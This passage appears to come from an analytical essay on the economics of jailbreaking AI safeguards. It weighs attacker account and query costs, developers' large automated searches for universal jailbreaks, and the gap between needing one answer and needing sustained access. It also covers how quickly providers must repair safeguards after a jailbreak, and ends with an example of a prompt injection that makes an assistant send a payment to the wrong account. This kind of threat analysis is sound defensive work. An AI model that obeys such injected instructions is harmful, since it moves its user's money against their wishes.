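Agents don't make queries or accounts cheaper. An attacker whose agent sends thousands of queries that trigger flags still has to replace the banned accounts. As skilled labor gets cheaper, new accounts make up more of the total cost, so query budgets become relatively more important.

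Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep searching after the release. At an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, over 20 times the novice's budget in Clymer and colleagues' model. A developer with that budget has a good chance of finding the attacks a novice's agent would find. It has less of an advantage over a state, which could afford a search of the same size.

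### One success or sustained access?

In the invented example, the attacker loses 30 working days to the safeguards because the project needs 60 answers and the provider keeps blocking the jailbreaks. An attacker who needs only one answer loses a day and a half. The same defenses can therefore seriously hinder a project that needs many answers but only slightly delay one that needs few.

Novices are more likely than specialists to need sustained access. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with most of the steps. A specialist stuck on a single step may need only one good answer, and can tell whether it is right.

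Long projects also give the provider time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices need time to carry out their plans. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be quick enough. If a jailbreak let somebody cause great harm within days, a month would be far too long, and the researchers leave that case unsolved.

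OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards seem to be aimed at sustained misuse. In a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, the company says they focus on "making malicious use at scale harder" while leaving everyday security work possible. That approach is suited to deterring a criminal group that needs the model's help every day to attack hundreds of companies. It does much less against a state that has spent a year preparing to break into one particular network.

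A single successful prompt injection can be enough even for a small-time criminal, for example if it makes an assistant send a large payment to the wrong account.
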